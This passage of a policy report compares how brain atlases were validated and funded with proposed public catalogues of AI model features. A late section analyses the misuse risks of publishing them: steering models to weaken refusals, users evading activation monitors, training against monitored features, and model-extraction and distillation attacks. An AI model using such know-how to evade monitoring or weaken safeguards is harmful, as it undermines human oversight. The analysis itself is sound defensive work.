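The hemibrain team had deliberately split types when in doubt, reasonably assuming that later researchers could merge them. But when Schlegel and colleagues reclassified one large group of neurons from scratch, about a third of the types regrouped neurons from several old types in ways that merging those types could not reproduce. With only one brain, even experts found it hard to tell a real difference between types from a quirk of the individual fly.

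Schlegel and colleagues therefore propose that neurons count as one type only if each resembles its counterparts in a second brain more closely than anything else in its own. To find these types, their software searches for the smallest clusters that contain roughly equal numbers of neurons from the hemibrain and from each side of the FlyWire brain.

Only 53% of the connections between cell types in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. Most of those that did not were weak, and connections with more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. These strong connections are 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses. Readers can therefore use the number of synapses to decide which connections to trust. The publisher of a model catalogue could look for a similar rule by measuring how often features of different frequencies and strengths recur.

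### What newer flies add

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It matches 97.5% of the fly's 166,691 neurons to a type in at least one earlier map. The journal version appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

The 2025 version argues that cell types are converging, because the team had to revise only about 4% of FlyWire neurons, compared with over 44% of hemibrain types in the earlier work. The trend is probably real, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of types. Four percent of FlyWire's neurons is about 5,600. Many fly cell types have just one neuron on each side of the brain, so if all the revised neurons belonged to such types, the revisions would affect about 2,800 types, or a third of the total.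 The true share is presumably lower, since other types have hundreds of neurons.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) adds the connectome of another female fly. The researchers linked 93.1% of the neurons in her central brain and nerve cord to a known type. They attribute the remaining difficulties to genetic differences, chance events in development and flaws in the data.

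Neither match rate replaces the 32% in the table, because each counts neurons with a known counterpart, not old types that survived a test. Both teams started from existing types instead of classifying most neurons from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. Schlegel and several colleagues also worked on both the FlyWire types and the male map. Having a group classify a new brain without seeing the old labels would be a harder test.

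### The Brain Imaging Data Structure

The second case is a file format, the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS). Laboratories used to organize brain scans in their own ways, so anyone reusing a dataset first had to work out what the files contained. BIDS sets rules for folders, file names and the text files that record scanner settings. For example, both people and software can identify a file whose name begins "sub-01_task-gambling_run-1" as coming from the first participant's first run of a gambling task.

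*The brain imaging data structure*, which introduced the standard in 2016, says it began at a meeting at Stanford in January 2015. The group first considered a more flexible system for recording where data came from, but researchers would have needed tools to write the necessary descriptions. They chose a simpler system that most laboratories could use. They then consulted the developers of the main analysis programs and asked for comments on mailing lists that reached over 5,000 researchers.

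An earlier public archive, OpenfMRI, had its own layout but no direct way to check whether a dataset followed it, so staff often had to sort out problems by hand with the data's owners. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* explains that the designers of BIDS therefore wanted rules that a program could check. The resulting validator can detect a missing file or a badly formed name, but not a scan placed in the wrong participant's folder. Similarly, a format checker for a model catalogue could confirm that every feature has a label, but not that the label is correct.

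Researchers extend BIDS to new kinds of data through formal proposals. For its first few years, though, the project relied heavily on its founder, Chris Gorgolewski. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS)*, when he left academia in March 2019, the project faced a leadership vacuum and an "existential crisis", which the community debated at a public meeting in Rome that year. An elected steering group now oversees the standard, and a separate group maintains the specification. A standard for model catalogues would need similar arrangements before regulators relied on it, especially if it grew out of a project as small as Neuronpedia.

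### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

The organizers of the 70-team study scanned 108 people with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen. During the scans, participants decided whether to accept gambles in which they could win or lose money. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes the dataset, which is in BIDS format and includes four runs of the task for each person.

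The organizers gave every team the raw scans, plus a version they had cleaned and aligned that teams could use instead. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible loss.

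Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the results in 2020. A critical commentary, *The Failure of Blobology*, lists the share of teams that answered yes for each hypothesis. The share was 84% for one hypothesis and about 6% for the least supported ones, so most teams agreed on those. For the other five, it ranged from about 20% to 37%. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. A reader who had seen only one team's paper could not have known whether that team was in the minority.

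No two teams used the same workflow. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that teams whose maps were smoother, partly because they blurred the scans more, were more likely to report an effect. The software package and the method of correcting for the large number of places tested also made a difference. Using the organizers' cleaned data made no significant difference, so standardizing the first steps of the analysis was not enough to produce agreement.

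Many teams' statistical maps were similar before they applied a cut-off for significance. Suppose two teams both calculate a value of 3.3 for the same region. If one team's correction requires at least 3.1 and the other's requires 3.5, they will give opposite answers. According to the commentary, the yes-or-no format caused some of the divergence. But the commentary also reports that the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands, with very little overlap between the groups' maps, so the format doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

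Researchers can combine the teams' results instead of choosing one. The 2020 study found significant agreement on some active regions when it pooled the teams' maps. The later paper on same-data meta-analysis used maps from 55 teams, and its method assumes that every team's analysis is correct. That assumption may be reasonable for volunteers with no stake in the result, but it would be too generous for a developer evaluating its own model.

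Other fields have had similar results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams of social scientists tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread, so hiring better analysts would probably not have removed it.

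Agreement was higher in parts of *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which tested a method that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of its 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset. Agreement tended to be stronger where earlier research clearly supported the expected answer. That pattern is less reassuring for model catalogues, because their most valuable entries would be findings nobody expected.

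BIDS let 70 teams work from the same files, as its designers intended, but it doesn't specify how much to blur a scan or where to set a cut-off. Newer extensions cover some processed results, such as tables of connections between brain regions. They can make analytical choices easier to report, but researchers still have to make those choices.

### Requirements for model catalogues

The ability to repeat a measurement exactly gives researchers studying a model a large advantage over brain researchers. A person's brain activity is never quite the same twice, and the FlyWire brain has been cut into slices. Schlegel and colleagues had to estimate how much of the variation between hemispheres came from imperfect reconstruction, and concluded that differences of up to 30% in a connection's strength might be entirely technical. A model with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same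 text, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

If two teams analyse the same text with the same model and dictionary but get different results, the cause must be in their code or settings. They can find it by swapping one step at a time. This works only if the developer keeps the exact weights after it stops selling the model. The developer should also publish the activations for a few short test passages so that a second team with access can confirm it is studying the same version.

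A developer should train each dictionary at least three times, because two runs can share well under half of their features. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three fly brain hemispheres to define cell types, and warn that the two hemispheres of one brain can share quirks. Dictionaries trained on the same text could also share quirks, so at least one run should use different text.

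The fly researchers' definition also suggests a better way to match features than a fixed similarity threshold, which is to check whether a feature is more similar to its counterpart in the second run than to anything in its own dictionary. In the invented example below, feature A clearly passes this test, even though its counterpart is not a very close match. Feature B has a closer match but fails because it is even more similar to a neighbour in its own dictionary, so the two runs may have divided one concept differently.

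| Feature in run 1 | Closest match in run 2 | Closest neighbour in run 1 | Threshold of 0.7 | Fly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.30 | Fails | Passes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | Passes | Fails |

The catalogue should keep features that fail the reproducibility test but mark them as provisional, because some may represent rare and dangerous concepts. FlyWire similarly gave many of its new cell types provisional names.

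Developers should publish analysis code that covers every step from the activations to the label scores, with all settings and random seeds. They should also publish feature strengths and scores before applying any cut-off, since the brain-scan teams agreed more at that stage than in their final answers. If a result depends on a debatable setting, the developer should report the result for several reasonable values of that setting. This would matter most for claims such as "the model has no feature for deception", since a stricter cut-off could produce that result.

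A feature label, like a cell type identified in a single fly, needs testing on new data. The test should use passages that the labelling model has never seen, including near misses, such as passages about other suspension bridges for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. An outside body should keep some of the passages secret so that developers can't tune their labels to the test.

Testing a random sample of 1,000 labels this way would estimate the share of good ones to within about three percentage points, so nobody needs to test millions. The graders should also receive some deliberately mismatched labels, because a grader who passes many of them is too lenient. The graders should not know which labels are mismatched, much as FlyWire's experts did not know which neurons were there to measure accuracy.

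A second team that reran the developer's code would catch mistakes and undisclosed settings, but would also reproduce any bad choices built into the code. The second team should therefore also train its own dictionary and write its own labels before seeing the developer's. The two teams could then report which features they both found, as Schlegel and colleagues did for cell types.

Replication should take much less labor than in flies, where proofreading each of the recent maps took between 33 and 44 person-years. For a model, the second team would mainly need computing power and, if the model is closed, access to its activations. It could reduce both needs by replicating only a few layers. The team should choose the layers itself, and only after the developer has published the catalogue, so that the developer can't take extra care with those layers.

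## Who paid for the brain atlases

Someone has to pay for the computing power a second team needs to check a catalogue, and for keeping the catalogue online as long as people cite it. Brain atlases offer three precedents: a billionaire who funded one institute in Seattle, a European project shared among 155 institutions, and American grants spread over many laboratories. They differed in who controlled the data and in what happened when the funding changed.

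### Paul Allen's institute

In September 2003 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, committed $100 million to start the Allen Institute. Its first project was an atlas of gene expression in the mouse brain, which shows where each gene is active. In its announcement, *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003), the institute promised public access to the data, estimated that the work would take about five years, and said it was exploring other private and government funding.

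The institute finished the atlas in three years with a single team, which had more than 80 members according to Drug Discovery News' *3-D map of mouse brain gene expression*. BioWorld reported that the atlas covers roughly 20,000 genes in 85 million images. Time put the cost at $41 million, or about $2,000 per gene, and NBC News' *Institute unveils full atlas of mouse brain* reported that the institute had budgeted $50 million. Because one team produced the whole atlas, the results were consistent, and users could compare two genes without wondering whether a difference came from two laboratories' methods.

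The institute released data before publishing a paper about it. It had scheduled the first release for early 2004, and the full atlas was public by September 2006. The paper appeared in *Nature* that December. University scientists often wait for the paper because their careers depend on publishing, and a rival could use their data to publish first. Allen was paying for the atlas itself, so the institute had less reason to wait.

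Scientists used the atlas before it was complete. The Allen Institute (2006) counted more than 4 million hits a month and about 250 scientists on any work day. The number of scientists is more informative. Over 21 work days, 4 million hits comes to about 760 per scientist per day, presumably because a page full of images registers many hits. For the institute's later human atlas, *The Human Brain Online* reported about 7,000 unique visitors a month. Use in published research is harder to measure. dkNET's registry record *Allen Brain Atlas* (2022) lists 237 mentions of the institute's atlases, but covers only open-access papers.

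Users soon depended on the institute's servers. Ben Barres, a neurology professor at Stanford, told NBC News that when access failed for a time, worried students and postdocs "came pouring into my office".

Allen also funded the institute after the first release. In 2012 he committed another $300 million for the first four years of a ten-year plan, bringing the total to $500 million (Allen Institute, 2018). Public money then became more important. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the institute nearly $100 million in 2017 to catalogue brain cell types (Allen Institute, 2017). Five later awards totaled more than $173 million, which the institute shares with partner institutions.

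Allen died in 2018. His estate gave the institute $125 million, but GeekWire reports that the institute used this money to launch a new immunology division. By then the brain atlases had other funders. A catalogue that relied on one donor would have been much more vulnerable to a change in that donor's interests.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project started in October 2013 and aimed to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes it as one of the largest research projects the EU has ever funded. Its funders had promised €1 billion, but it received €607 million. The EU provided €406 million of this, and the total includes the partners' own contributions, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*. Laboratories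 competed for grants in each of the project's four funding phases.

In July 2014, during the project's first year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission. They objected that the project was too narrow, that its leaders had cut cognitive neuroscience from the core plan, and that its governance was not transparent. They threatened a boycott if the Commission didn't act.

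A mediation committee reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It found that members of the project's board were managing the work, supervising it and receiving funding from it. It recommended a new governance structure and the return of cognitive neuroscience. By then the board had voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee, which included the project's founder, Henry Markram. The mediation was not fully independent, because the mediation committee's chair, Wolfgang Marquardt, headed Forschungszentrum Jülich, a partner in the project.

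The project's aims changed too. For the last phase, from April 2020 to September 2023, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists the EBRAINS research infrastructure as the first objective and a multi-level atlas of the human brain as the second. Modelling brain activity was still an objective, but the project's most lasting product would be infrastructure for storing and using data.

The Human Brain Project ended on September 30, 2023, and Scientific American reported that year that funding for EBRAINS was still uncertain. The European Commission then granted EBRAINS €38 million for 2024 to 2026, or about €13 million a year, compared with the average of about €41 million a year that the EU had given the project. EBRAINS doesn't have to pay for all the research that the project did, but it has to maintain the data and software from a decade of that research on a three-year grant.

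Published figures measure the project's output better than they measure how often people use its atlas. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications. An expert panel assessed all ten years of the project for the Commission and reached a strongly positive conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS has an interest in reporting that verdict.

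### The BRAIN Initiative

The US BRAIN Initiative began in 2013 and funds many research groups through ten of NIH's institutes and centers. Its largest atlas project is the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), which aims to map the cell types of the human brain. When it announced BICAN in 2022, the NIH BRAIN Initiative expected to spend about $100 million a year for five years on 11 grants.

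Researchers keep their data in separate archives for different kinds of measurement, and NIH controls data sharing mainly through grant conditions. NIH's *Notice of Data Sharing Policy for the BRAIN Initiative* (2019) requires applicants to name the archive and data standard they will use and to provide a timetable. NIH expects them to submit data every six months. The archive keeps the data private until the researchers publish a paper that uses it or their award ends, whichever comes first. Applicants should include the cost of preparing the data in their budgets, so that the grant funds data sharing as well as research.

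The six-month rule would suit model catalogues well, because it lets archives check files while the people who made them are still working on the project. The privacy rule would not, because a researcher with a five-year award and no paper could keep data private for five years.

The initiative's own budget has been unstable. It comes from the regular budgets of the ten institutes and centers and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that scheduled extra money for 2017 to 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those through 2025 are from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 are from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026).

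| Fiscal year | Regular budgets | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The initiative's funding problems began in 2023, its best year, when Congress cut its regular funding by $238 million as its temporary Cures Act money rose by $298 million. The Cures Act money then fell on schedule, but Congress did not restore the regular funding. The total budget dropped by 40% in 2024 and another 20% in 2025. If NIH paid BICAN the planned $100 million in 2025, the atlas network took up nearly a third of the initiative's budget that year, up from about 15% in 2023.

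The Cures Act money has now ended. If Congress keeps regular funding at $234 million, the 2027 total will be 45% below that of 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million, the same as the regular funding in 2022. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows that the bill the House Appropriations Committee advanced in June 2026 would add only $62 million for the neurology institute and nothing for the mental health institute, two of the ten institutes. Even if the neurology institute spent its entire increase on the initiative, it would replace less than a third of the lost $195 million. The 2027 figure is not final, because Congress has so far agreed only on a stopgap that funds the government until December 11, 2026, according to the Academy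 for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026).

Researchers also get less notice of grant deadlines. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that NIH gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for one new BRAIN program, a timeline that a former grant recipient called "crazy".

### Upkeep after the first release

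The BRAIN Initiative did better than most funders at paying for upkeep. Ordinary federal grants usually last three years and favour new projects, but archives need continuing support. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* explains that software goes out of date and storage and bandwidth cost money every month. The initiative therefore gives its data archives renewable five-year grants. It also pays for coordination. In 2022 the Allen Institute received $2.24 million to manage BICAN's operations, standards and outreach, according to NIH's *A Community Resource for Single Cell Data in the Brain* (2022).

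Martone (2024), in *The past, present and future of neuroscience data sharing*, checked on 18 repositories listed in a 2014 survey. By 2023, four were out of service and three had stopped taking data. In a larger registry, 71 of 563 neuroscience resources, or about 13%, appeared to be out of service. Martone considers this fairly good, because 63% of a group of biology databases founded in the late twentieth century were defunct by 2015. The comparison somewhat favors neuroscience, since many of its resources have had less time to fail.

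Researchers also actively use only a handful of the thousands of biomedical repositories, according to an analysis Martone cites. This is a reason to put model catalogues on one or two shared hosts instead of having every developer build a website. Martone recommends that repositories share infrastructure, publish a policy on how long they will keep data, and have an exit plan in case their funding ends. Neuronpedia, which runs on small grants and donations, including some from Anthropic, would need an exit plan before becoming the official host.

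### A model's short life

The Allen mouse atlas cost $41 million to produce and has been in use for 20 years, which comes to about $2 million a year, excluding upkeep. Mouse brains have not changed since 2006, so the data can be as useful now as when the institute collected it.

Developers replace frontier models within months. If a catalogue described the current model for only nine months, it would have to cost about $1.5 million to match the mouse atlas's cost per year of service, and somebody would then have to pay for the next catalogue. Speed matters as much as cost. Even Google DeepMind, with its own models and computers, released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after Gemma 3, and Gemma 4 has since succeeded Gemma 3. A team that took three years, as the Allen Institute did, would describe a model that few people still used.

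This comparison slightly understates the value of model catalogues. Later catalogues can reuse the code, staff and test passages from earlier ones, and an old catalogue can still be useful for research. Researchers still train dictionaries on GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. A closed model's catalogue would stay useful only if the developer preserved the model and gave outsiders access.

Funders should therefore treat the two kinds of spending differently. They have to pay for new dictionaries and labels with each major model, on the developer's schedule. The file format, the host, the tests and the people who run them can serve many models and need steady funding. A five-year research grant would suit this lasting work but would be too slow for the dictionaries and labels.

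### Who could pay for model catalogues

A philanthropist could move faster than a government and fund a single team, as Allen did. This could work very well for open-weight models. For closed models, a donor would need the developer's cooperation, whereas the Allen Institute could get its own mice. A donor could still pay for the host and for independent checks.

Montojo (2026), in *From Discovery to Hope*, argues that philanthropy cannot match the reach and endurance of federal funding. Montojo is president of the Dana Foundation, a private partner of the BRAIN Initiative, and so has experience with both. The argument seems right about reach, but it is harder to accept about endurance, because the initiative's budget fell by more than half in two years, while Allen's support lasted until the institute had other funders.

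The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes public funding through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product before it exists. It also recommends that US agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. The memo is about interpretability in general, but an agency could make an atlas a condition of a contract and require it before the model goes into use. That would give developers a commercial reason to produce one.

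Prizes, market commitments and purchasing preferences work only if someone can tell a good catalogue from a bad one. The memo concedes that ranking developers' interpretability work is currently difficult and that standard metrics may be premature. Label scores would be a poor basis for payment because they are easy to inflate. Tax credits avoid this problem only because they reward spending regardless of what it produces. Grants to develop better tests are a safer use of public money for now.

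The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, since it already has what the work requires and can start before releasing the model. The developer also profits from the model, so it is reasonable to expect it to pay for the examination.

A developer that pays for an atlas of its own model has a conflict of interest. Paul Allen, who funded the mouse brain atlas, had nothing to lose from what it showed, but a developer could face a delayed launch, lost customers or an investigation if its atlas revealed a serious fault. It can avoid this without falsifying anything by choosing which layers and feature dictionaries to publish, and it can usually defend those choices on scientific grounds. Even honest staff may look harder for errors in a result that would embarrass their employer than in one that would please it.

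A levy could separate the payment from these choices. Each frontier developer would pay a fee set by law, and an independent body would use the money to run the host, choose some of the layers and hire a second team. Drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration when they apply to sell new medicines. Running such a body could cost little by the industry's standards. Five developers paying about $450,000 each would cover what NIH gave the Allen Institute in 2022 to coordinate BICAN, though the replications would cost extra.

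A levy would still leave some conflicts of interest. If the companies could negotiate the fee each year, they could threaten the budget of a body that criticized them, so the law should fix the fee for several years. It should also keep the companies off the body's board, to avoid repeating the Human Brain Project's mistake of having people supervise work they benefited from. Small developers and publishers of free open-weight models might need an exemption, since a flat fee would hurt them far more than it would hurt a large company.

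It would be most practical for developers to pay for building their own catalogues and for a levy to pay for the shared host and the checks. Public grants and donations could fund new methods and catalogues of open-weight models. Developers should also deposit a copy of each published catalogue with the host on the day of release, so it remains available if the company closes, loses interest or wants an old model forgotten.

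## Security and misuse costs of publishing model internals

A levy could pay for building and checking catalogues, but it would do nothing about misuse. Critics of publication can object that a catalogue might help people weaken a model's safeguards, reveal what the developer monitors, expose private text, help competitors copy the model, or speed up AI progress.

The evidence for these concerns is uneven. Researchers have weakened safeguards in open-weight models and extracted part of a closed model. Companies have used models' answers to copy them, and engineers have based new designs on interpretability findings. None of this required a published feature catalogue. There seem to be no documented cases of a catalogue leaking private text or helping anyone avoid a monitor, so only arguments support those two concerns.

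### What an attacker would gain

The risk of a release depends on how much it adds to what an attacker already has. An attacker has all of an open-weight model, but normally only a closed model's answers to prompts.

| What the developer publishes | Attacker's gain: open-weight model | Attacker's gain: closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A quicker way to find features | A list of concepts the developer can detect, and hints about the training text |
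| Examples | Private text, if the passages come from the developer's own data | The same |
| Decoder vectors | Directions the attacker could have found independently | The model's width, and directions that are useless without the weights |
| Full dictionary and live steering | Savings on computing | Feedback on which features a prompt activates, and some control over the model |

An atlas of an open-weight model mostly saves attackers time, except that any private text it contains would be much harder to get from the weights. For a closed model, live steering is the riskiest item because it gives outsiders access they don't otherwise have. The dictionary files do little harm unless somebody steals the weights.

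### Weakening a model's safeguards

People who can run an open-weight model can use directions in its activations to weaken its refusals of harmful requests. This is a demonstrated risk of releasing weights, and publishing an atlas probably adds little to it.

Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and safety behaviour depends heavily on training. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions alone, and 73% of the harmful requests in its test succeeded. Adding 8,000 safety examples to the training reduced this to 22%. Catalogue features are also a fairly weak way to control a model. In the AxBench tests, features chosen by their labels steered models less well than simpler methods that need no dictionary.

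Steering may still be more useful for causing harm than for improving a model. The Qwen Team tried using features to produce better answers for training, but steering was not enough for problems that require several precise steps. The team concluded that undesirable behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour. It also acknowledges that interpretability research still lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse, and its usage terms are almost impossible to enforce against private users.

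If a developer left features related to refusals out of an open-weight model's catalogue, an attacker could train another dictionary to find them. The omission would therefore mostly inconvenience safety researchers.

If somebody stole a closed model's weights, they could use its published decoder vectors to steer the model without paying to train a dictionary. Most of the damage would still come from the theft itself, because the thief would have all the model's abilities and could retrain it. A catalogue would matter most to a thief who could afford to run the model but not to train it. Developers can't recall published files, so they have to consider the risk of theft for as long as the model is dangerous, even after they stop selling it.

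A developer could reduce this risk by applying the same secret rotation R to every decoder vector before publishing it. Rotations preserve lengths and angles:

(R·u) · (R·v) = u · v

For example, a quarter turn changes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The sum of the products is 0.6 before and after. Readers could still search for features suspiciously close together, but the published vectors would point in the wrong directions inside the stolen model. The thief could probably work out the rotation by training a new dictionary, but would then have little need for the published one. Researchers would have to test how well rotation protects a model before a standard relied on it.

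### Revealing what the developer monitors

Developers can monitor a model's activations while people use it, for instance to flag conversations about weapons. If a developer published the features that its monitor relies on, some users might try to avoid activating them. Later models could also learn about the monitor, because developers train models on text from the web.

The risk that users will evade a monitor depends on whether they can see how their prompts affect the features it tracks. A person who knows that a closed model's developer monitors a certain feature still can't see whether a prompt activates it. A live service that displayed feature strengths would let them see this. The developer should therefore run the monitor separately from the public service and never show its results there.

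Developers could publish the catalogue and build the monitor from private probes instead of catalogue features. They have a good reason to use probes anyway, because an ordinary probe detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did in Google DeepMind's tests. The separation between catalogue and monitor would be imperfect, since the catalogue might contain features that closely resemble a probe.

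Developers can also make a monitored feature less informative by training against it. In a harmless example from the Qwen Team's work on language switching, training that penalized Chinese-language features still left Qwen3-8B with more than two-thirds of its unwanted switches into Chinese. After such training, a low value for the penalized feature is weaker evidence that the behaviour has gone. A developer can make this mistake without publishing anything, and publication could help outsiders catch it if the catalogue listed every feature used in training.

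The host could put a fixed marker string on every page of a catalogue, as the makers of some benchmarks do, so that developers could easily filter the pages out of later models' training data, though nothing would force them to. It is unclear how much a model could do with the information, because it would need some control over its own activations to use it. For important tests, the safest approach is for the developer or an outside body to keep some of the material secret.

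### Private text in the examples

Top activating examples are exact passages of text, so they could expose material that the developer has no right to publish. The Qwen Team and Google both trained their dictionaries on in-house data, which may contain licensed books or personal details. Examples taken from that data would be readable, unlike the trained dictionary, which is a file of numbers. Rare features are the most worrying because their strongest examples are likely to be unusual passages, such as the only document that mentions a particular person.

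A catalogue could expose a large amount of text, up to the amount the developer searched for examples. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 12 million live features. If Anthropic had shown 20 passages of 100 tokens for each feature, with no passage repeated, the catalogue would have contained about 24 billion tokens. The labelling procedure that Paulo and colleagues described searched only 10 million tokens.

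To avoid publishing private text, a developer can train the dictionary on it but take all the examples from public text. The examples in Anthropic's feature browser for Claude 3 Sonnet came from public research datasets. Public datasets can also contain copyrighted or personal material, but showing a passage that is already online does much less additional harm. The model that labels the features should also see only public passages, because it might otherwise copy a name or a confidential phrase into a label.

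Using examples from public datasets makes some entries less informative, because those datasets may lack conversations with the model, as the ones Anthropic used did. A developer could fill the gap with invented conversations, or with real ones whose users had agreed to publication, since consent to training does not cover publication.

The private text may also contain the evidence that auditors need, as the incriminating documents did in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit. Public examples might omit such evidence, although assessors with confidential access could still examine the private examples.

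### Help for competitors

Competitors already copy closed models using their answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. One of the six is Alibaba, whose Qwen Team published Qwen-Scope.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies call the technique itself legitimate, but say these companies broke the developers' terms of use and disguised their requests by routing them through proxy services. The companies also collected the models' written reasoning. The White House had made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the copies' abilities might not hold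 up as detection improved. If answers become harder to collect, competitors will have more reason to want information about a model's internals.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "black-box distillation" for copying a model using only its text outputs. White-box distillation also uses the original model's token probabilities or activations, which developers of closed models don't normally provide in full. An atlas could help a competitor if it made white-box distillation possible.

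*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured how much activations help in training smaller "student" models from a larger "teacher", Qwen3-8B. The researchers built the students by copying some of the teacher's 36 layers, trained them in different ways, and tested them on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The teacher scored 77%, and guessing would score 25%.

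| What the student learned from | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, with the teacher's probabilities and activations | 36.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| Training data, with the teacher's probabilities | 33.8% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Training data only | 29.5% | 43.0% | 57.2% |

Activations added two to three percentage points, while probabilities alone had added four to nine. The students also had advantages that a competitor would lack. They started with the teacher's own layers and had the same width, so the researchers could match their activations to the teacher's directly.

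A static catalogue would help a competitor even less than the table suggests. White-box distillation uses the teacher model's activations on every piece of training text, but a catalogue shows only how strongly individual features activate on a few passages.

If a live service returned the strengths of all the features for any text, a competitor with the decoder could reconstruct the activation, except for the variance that the dictionary fails to explain. To prevent this, the developer could limit the number of queries and return only a few requested features at a time.

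Defences against copying could also interfere with outside checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. A researcher who sent thousands of automated prompts to test a catalogue's labels could be mistaken for a copier and unknowingly receive altered answers. Developers would need to register such researchers and exempt them.

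Summary statistics could help a competitor plan a copy of a model. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a formula for how wide a student model must be to represent all of the teacher's features without interference. The formula uses the number of features, how sparsely they activate and how important each one is, which researchers can estimate with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For the small open model Pythia 410M, the formula gave a width of 1,065 to 1,186, more than the model's actual width of 1,024. Copies can be narrower because leaving out many unimportant features reduces performance only slightly. A competitor might save some computing by estimating that reduction in advance, but could get a similar answer by training students of several widths.

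A catalogue could also reveal design details that a developer wants to keep secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that outsiders could already obtain one of these, the width, from some closed models. A model's last step multiplies its final activation g by a table W to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W·g

A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes all their scores from only h numbers, where h is its width. If h were 2, scaling and adding two typical lists of scores would produce every other list. An attacker can therefore estimate h by sending many random prompts and counting how many of the resulting lists are independent of one another. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the model's true width.

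Carlini and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this attack on commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract further layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

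A single published decoder vector would reveal the model's width, h, the number OpenAI wanted to keep secret, because the vector has h entries. Rotating the vectors wouldn't hide h, and neither would publishing a large table of the angles between features, since counting the table's independent rows would also give h. A short list of each feature's nearest neighbours would reveal much less. But width is a fairly minor secret. It gives competitors a clue to the model's size, but that clue is far less useful for building a copy than the billions of tokens they have already taken.

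### Faster progress in AI

Understanding how models work could help people build more capable ones as well as safer ones. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and inference among the goals of interpretability research. Publishing an atlas could therefore speed up AI development even if nobody misused it or copied the model it described.

Hobbhahn and Chan opened a debate about the risks of publication with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They acknowledged that most past progress in AI had come from trial and error and high-level insights, and very little from interpreting particular networks. But they thought interpretability tools good enough to make AI much safer would probably also make it more capable. They recommended that researchers publish work widely if it had little potential to increase capabilities, and share it with a few trusted people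 first if it had a lot.

One commenter replied that publishing would help safety relative to capabilities, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. Another doubted that anyone could separate safety knowledge from capabilities knowledge, just as the same physics underlies nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured a large community that shared research only among its members and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda thought secrecy would do more harm than publishing, because it would hold back a field that still had a lot to learn.

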